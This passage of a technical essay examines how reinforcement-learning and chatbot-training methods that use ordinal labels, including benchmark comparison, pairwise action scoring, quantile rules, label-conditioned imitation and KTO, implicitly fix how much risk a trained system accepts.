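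A learned reward that ranks behaviours more accurately doesn't always produce a better policy. Kharyal and colleagues measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of the behaviours seen in training matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the running cheetah task, R4 scored 0.60 and PEBBLE, a comparison method, scored 0.88, but R4's policy earned 748 and PEBBLE's earned 464.

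### Beating a benchmark

The methods above learn a reward and then maximise its expected sum. Weng instead proposes maximising the chance that a label drawn at random from the policy's behaviour is at least as good as one drawn from a benchmark. The benchmark is a chosen mix of labels, such as those an existing system receives.

Suppose the benchmark contains shares g, n and b of good, normal and bad. A bad label is at least as good as the benchmark's with probability b, a normal one with probability b + n, and a good one always. These three probabilities act as rewards, so the rule is a coding with

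m = (b + n - b) / (1 - b) = n / (n + g)

| Benchmark (good, normal, bad) | m |
|---|---|
| One third each | 0.5 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.75 |
| 50%, 48%, 2% | 0.49 |
| Always normal | 1 |
| Always good | 0 |

The second and third rows are the chatbot from the section on training algorithms, before and after it improved. An engineer who updated the benchmark after each round of training would therefore make the chatbot bolder, probably without meaning to. The benchmark's failure rate doesn't itself affect m. A benchmark with equal shares of good and normal gives an m of 0.5 whether it fails 2% or 80% of the time.

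In a follow-up paper, *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, Weng concedes that using a reference point moves the difficulty from setting rewards to picking the benchmark. He also observes that evenly spaced rewards are equivalent to a benchmark containing every label in equal shares, so engineers who use (1, 0, -1) have implicitly picked a benchmark too. A benchmark can still be easier to justify than a number. For example, someone planning a robot's route through dangerous ground may be able to identify an acceptable path even if they can't say how many times worse "very dangerous" is than "dangerous".

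### Choosing the action with the better label

Another method compares the available actions with each other instead of with a benchmark. In *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) estimate how often each label will follow each action, giving less weight to labels further in the future, and convert these counts into proportions. An action's score is its chance of producing a better label than another available action, averaged over the other actions, with a tie counting as half a win.

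Comparing behaviours by their shares of each label removes the need to choose a zero point. In the example of the robot with the tray, delivering the tray gives 13% good labels and 87% normal, wandering gives only normal labels, and dropping the tray gives only bad ones. Delivering therefore ranks above wandering, and wandering ranks above dropping.

The rule handles rare disasters much less well. Zap and colleagues motivate it partly with medicine, where no number of cured patients should make up for a death. But suppose one drug improves every patient's condition, while another cures 99% and kills 1%. The second drug gives the better result in 99% of comparisons, so it scores 0.99 and the rule picks it. The score would be the same if the worst outcome were a mild headache instead of death, as long as the headache still ranked below "improved". The rule would even pick a drug that cured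 51% and killed 49%, because it picks any option with more than a 50% chance of beating a certain middle outcome, however bad the worst outcome is.

Comparing options in pairs can also go round in a circle. Weng gives an example with five labels. Policy A gets the second-best label 51% of the time and the worst otherwise, B always gets the middle one, and C gets the best 49% of the time and the second-worst otherwise. A beats B in 51% of comparisons, B beats C in 51%, and C beats A in 74%. This can't happen with three labels, because the comparison then always favours the option with the higher value of

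P(normal or better) / P(normal or worse)

Zap and colleagues tested their method on balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part arm. In most settings it performed about as well as standard algorithms with the original rewards, and it often did better than the same algorithms with altered rewards. On the arm task, the deep-learning version succeeded nearly every time, while a standard network with altered rewards succeeded about 60% of the time. The alteration subtracted the lowest reward and divided by 100, which changes the zero point and the size of the rewards but not their relative spacing. The arm task also normally has only two reward levels, -1 for each step and 0 at the goal, so the result provides no evidence about m.

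### Quantiles

A *quantile* rule scores a policy by the best label that it reaches or exceeds with at least a chosen probability. If the tolerance τ is 10%, that probability is 90%. With a tolerance of 50%, the score is the median label.

*Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) shows how to find the best policy when each label describes a whole episode. Suppose the labels are bad, normal and good, and the engineer accepts a 10% chance of missing the target label. The engineer first finds the policy with the highest chance of a good episode, and keeps it if that chance is at least 90%. Otherwise, the engineer finds the policy with the highest chance of a normal episode or better. Each search uses a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it, and replacing the 1 with any other positive number would not change which policy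 is best. Longer scales need only a few more searches, because each search rules out about half of the remaining labels.

This method uses only the order of the labels, but someone still has to choose the tolerance, τ. A gamble between good and bad is preferred to a certain normal when it yields good at least 90% of the time, so for this choice 1 - τ sets the required probability, just as m does.

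The rule compares gambles differently from any expected reward. It treats a gamble that fails 20% of the time and one that fails 80% of the time as equal, because both failure rates exceed the tolerance and so both gambles score bad. It ignores failures within the tolerance. Weng regards this insensitivity as a strength, since a small change far from the quantile can't alter the best policy, but it would be a poor property in a system whose rare failures kill people.

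Quantile rules can also produce inconsistent choices over time. In an example from Weng's second paper, policy A gives 52% good and 48% bad, and policy B gives 62% normal and 38% bad. A has the better median. But suppose a fair coin toss first decides whether the system chooses between A and B or instead gets 40% normal and 60% bad. Before the toss, planning to choose A gives 54% bad overall, so the median is bad, while planning to choose B gives 51% normal and 49% bad, so the median is normal. The best plan is therefore to choose B, but a system that reconsiders after the toss will switch to A. This violates the independence condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Gilbert and colleagues deal with it by having the system stick to its original plan.

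### Asking for a good reply

A language model can also learn from labels without maximising a reward. Engineers put each reply's label in front of it and train the model to imitate the reply. The model learns what good, normal and bad replies look like. When people use it, the software puts "good" in front of every request. Quark (2022) did this with labels based on a reward score, and SteerLM (2023) with ratings of qualities such as helpfulness.

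Training here uses the labels only as names, without their order. The engineer chooses which label to ask for, and asking for the top one can be reckless. Suppose half the training replies about the wine stain give the cautious advice, which is always normal, and half recommend the home remedy, which is good 60% of the time and bad 40%. Every reply labelled good recommends the remedy, so a model that has learned its data perfectly will recommend it every time when asked for a good reply. It would do the same if the remedy were good only 5% of the time, because it imitates the replies labelled good regardless of how rare they were.

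Merging good and normal into one label helps a little. Out of 100 replies, 50 cautious ones and 30 successful remedies would then share the top label, so the model would give the cautious advice 50 times out of 80, or 62.5% of the time. That figure still depends on how common each kind of reply was in the data, rather than on a decision about risk.

The method has recently become popular for robots, in a form that avoids this problem. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a robot-control model that learns from demonstrations and its own experience. A second network estimates the advantage of each action, a threshold turns the estimate into a positive or negative label, and the model is later given the positive label when it controls the robot. According to *ExToken* (2026), the same policy learns to act both with and without the label. *ALIGN* (2026) describes another robot system that turns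 an estimated advantage into one of two labels.

An advantage is a difference between expected returns, which average over possible outcomes, so one lucky success doesn't give a positive label to an action that usually fails. But returns need numeric rewards, so the engineer still has to choose a numeric coding for the ratings, and now a threshold as well. Earlier work set the threshold at zero and increased the label's influence when the robot acted. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* warns that increasing this influence can make the robot's behaviour aggressive.

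### Desirable and undesirable

*KTO* (2024) trains a chatbot directly on replies that someone has marked desirable or undesirable, with no reward model. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The method measures how much more likely a reply has become since training began:

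r = log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

It then compares r with a reference point z₀, an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. As *SLIME* (2026) writes it out, with s = σ(β(r - z₀)) and β setting the sensitivity, the loss for one reply is

- λ_D × (1 - s) if the reply is desirable
- λ_U × s if it is undesirable

The first loss falls as the reply becomes more likely, and the second falls as it becomes less likely. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts the method to image generators, explicitly codes desirable images as 1 and undesirable ones as -1.

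With two labels there is no spacing to choose, but the weights λ_D and λ_U do a similar job when raters disagree. If a share p of raters call a reply desirable, its average loss is

p × λ_D × (1 - s) + (1 - p) × λ_U × s

This is a straight line in s, so training makes the reply more likely whenever pλ_D is greater than (1 - p)λ_U, which means whenever

p > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U)

With a weight of 1 on good labels and 3 on bad ones, the loss favours a reply only if more than 75% of raters call it good, just as if the engineer had coded good as 1, bad as -3 and leaving the reply alone as 0. Because the loss is a straight line with no minimum in the middle, it pushes a reply that 76% of raters like in the same direction as one that everybody likes, only less strongly.

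An engineer with three labels has to choose m again, either by counting "normal" as desirable, counting it as undesirable, or giving it a smaller weight of its own.

The weights can also correct for missing examples, though this can conflict with their first use. *KTO* reports that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model still matched or beat one trained on comparisons after losing 90% of its desirable examples. If those examples are removed at random, raising λ_D tenfold restores the original balance. For example, if 60 of 100 raters liked a reply and 40 disliked it, removing 90% of the approvals leaves 6 against 40 complaints, and multiplying the weight of each approval by 10 restores the ratio of 60 to 40.

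But ratings can also be unbalanced because users are mostly satisfied. If 90% of ratings are thumbs up and an engineer sets λ_U to 9 and λ_D to 1 to balance the two classes, training will also discourage any reply that fewer than 90% of users like.
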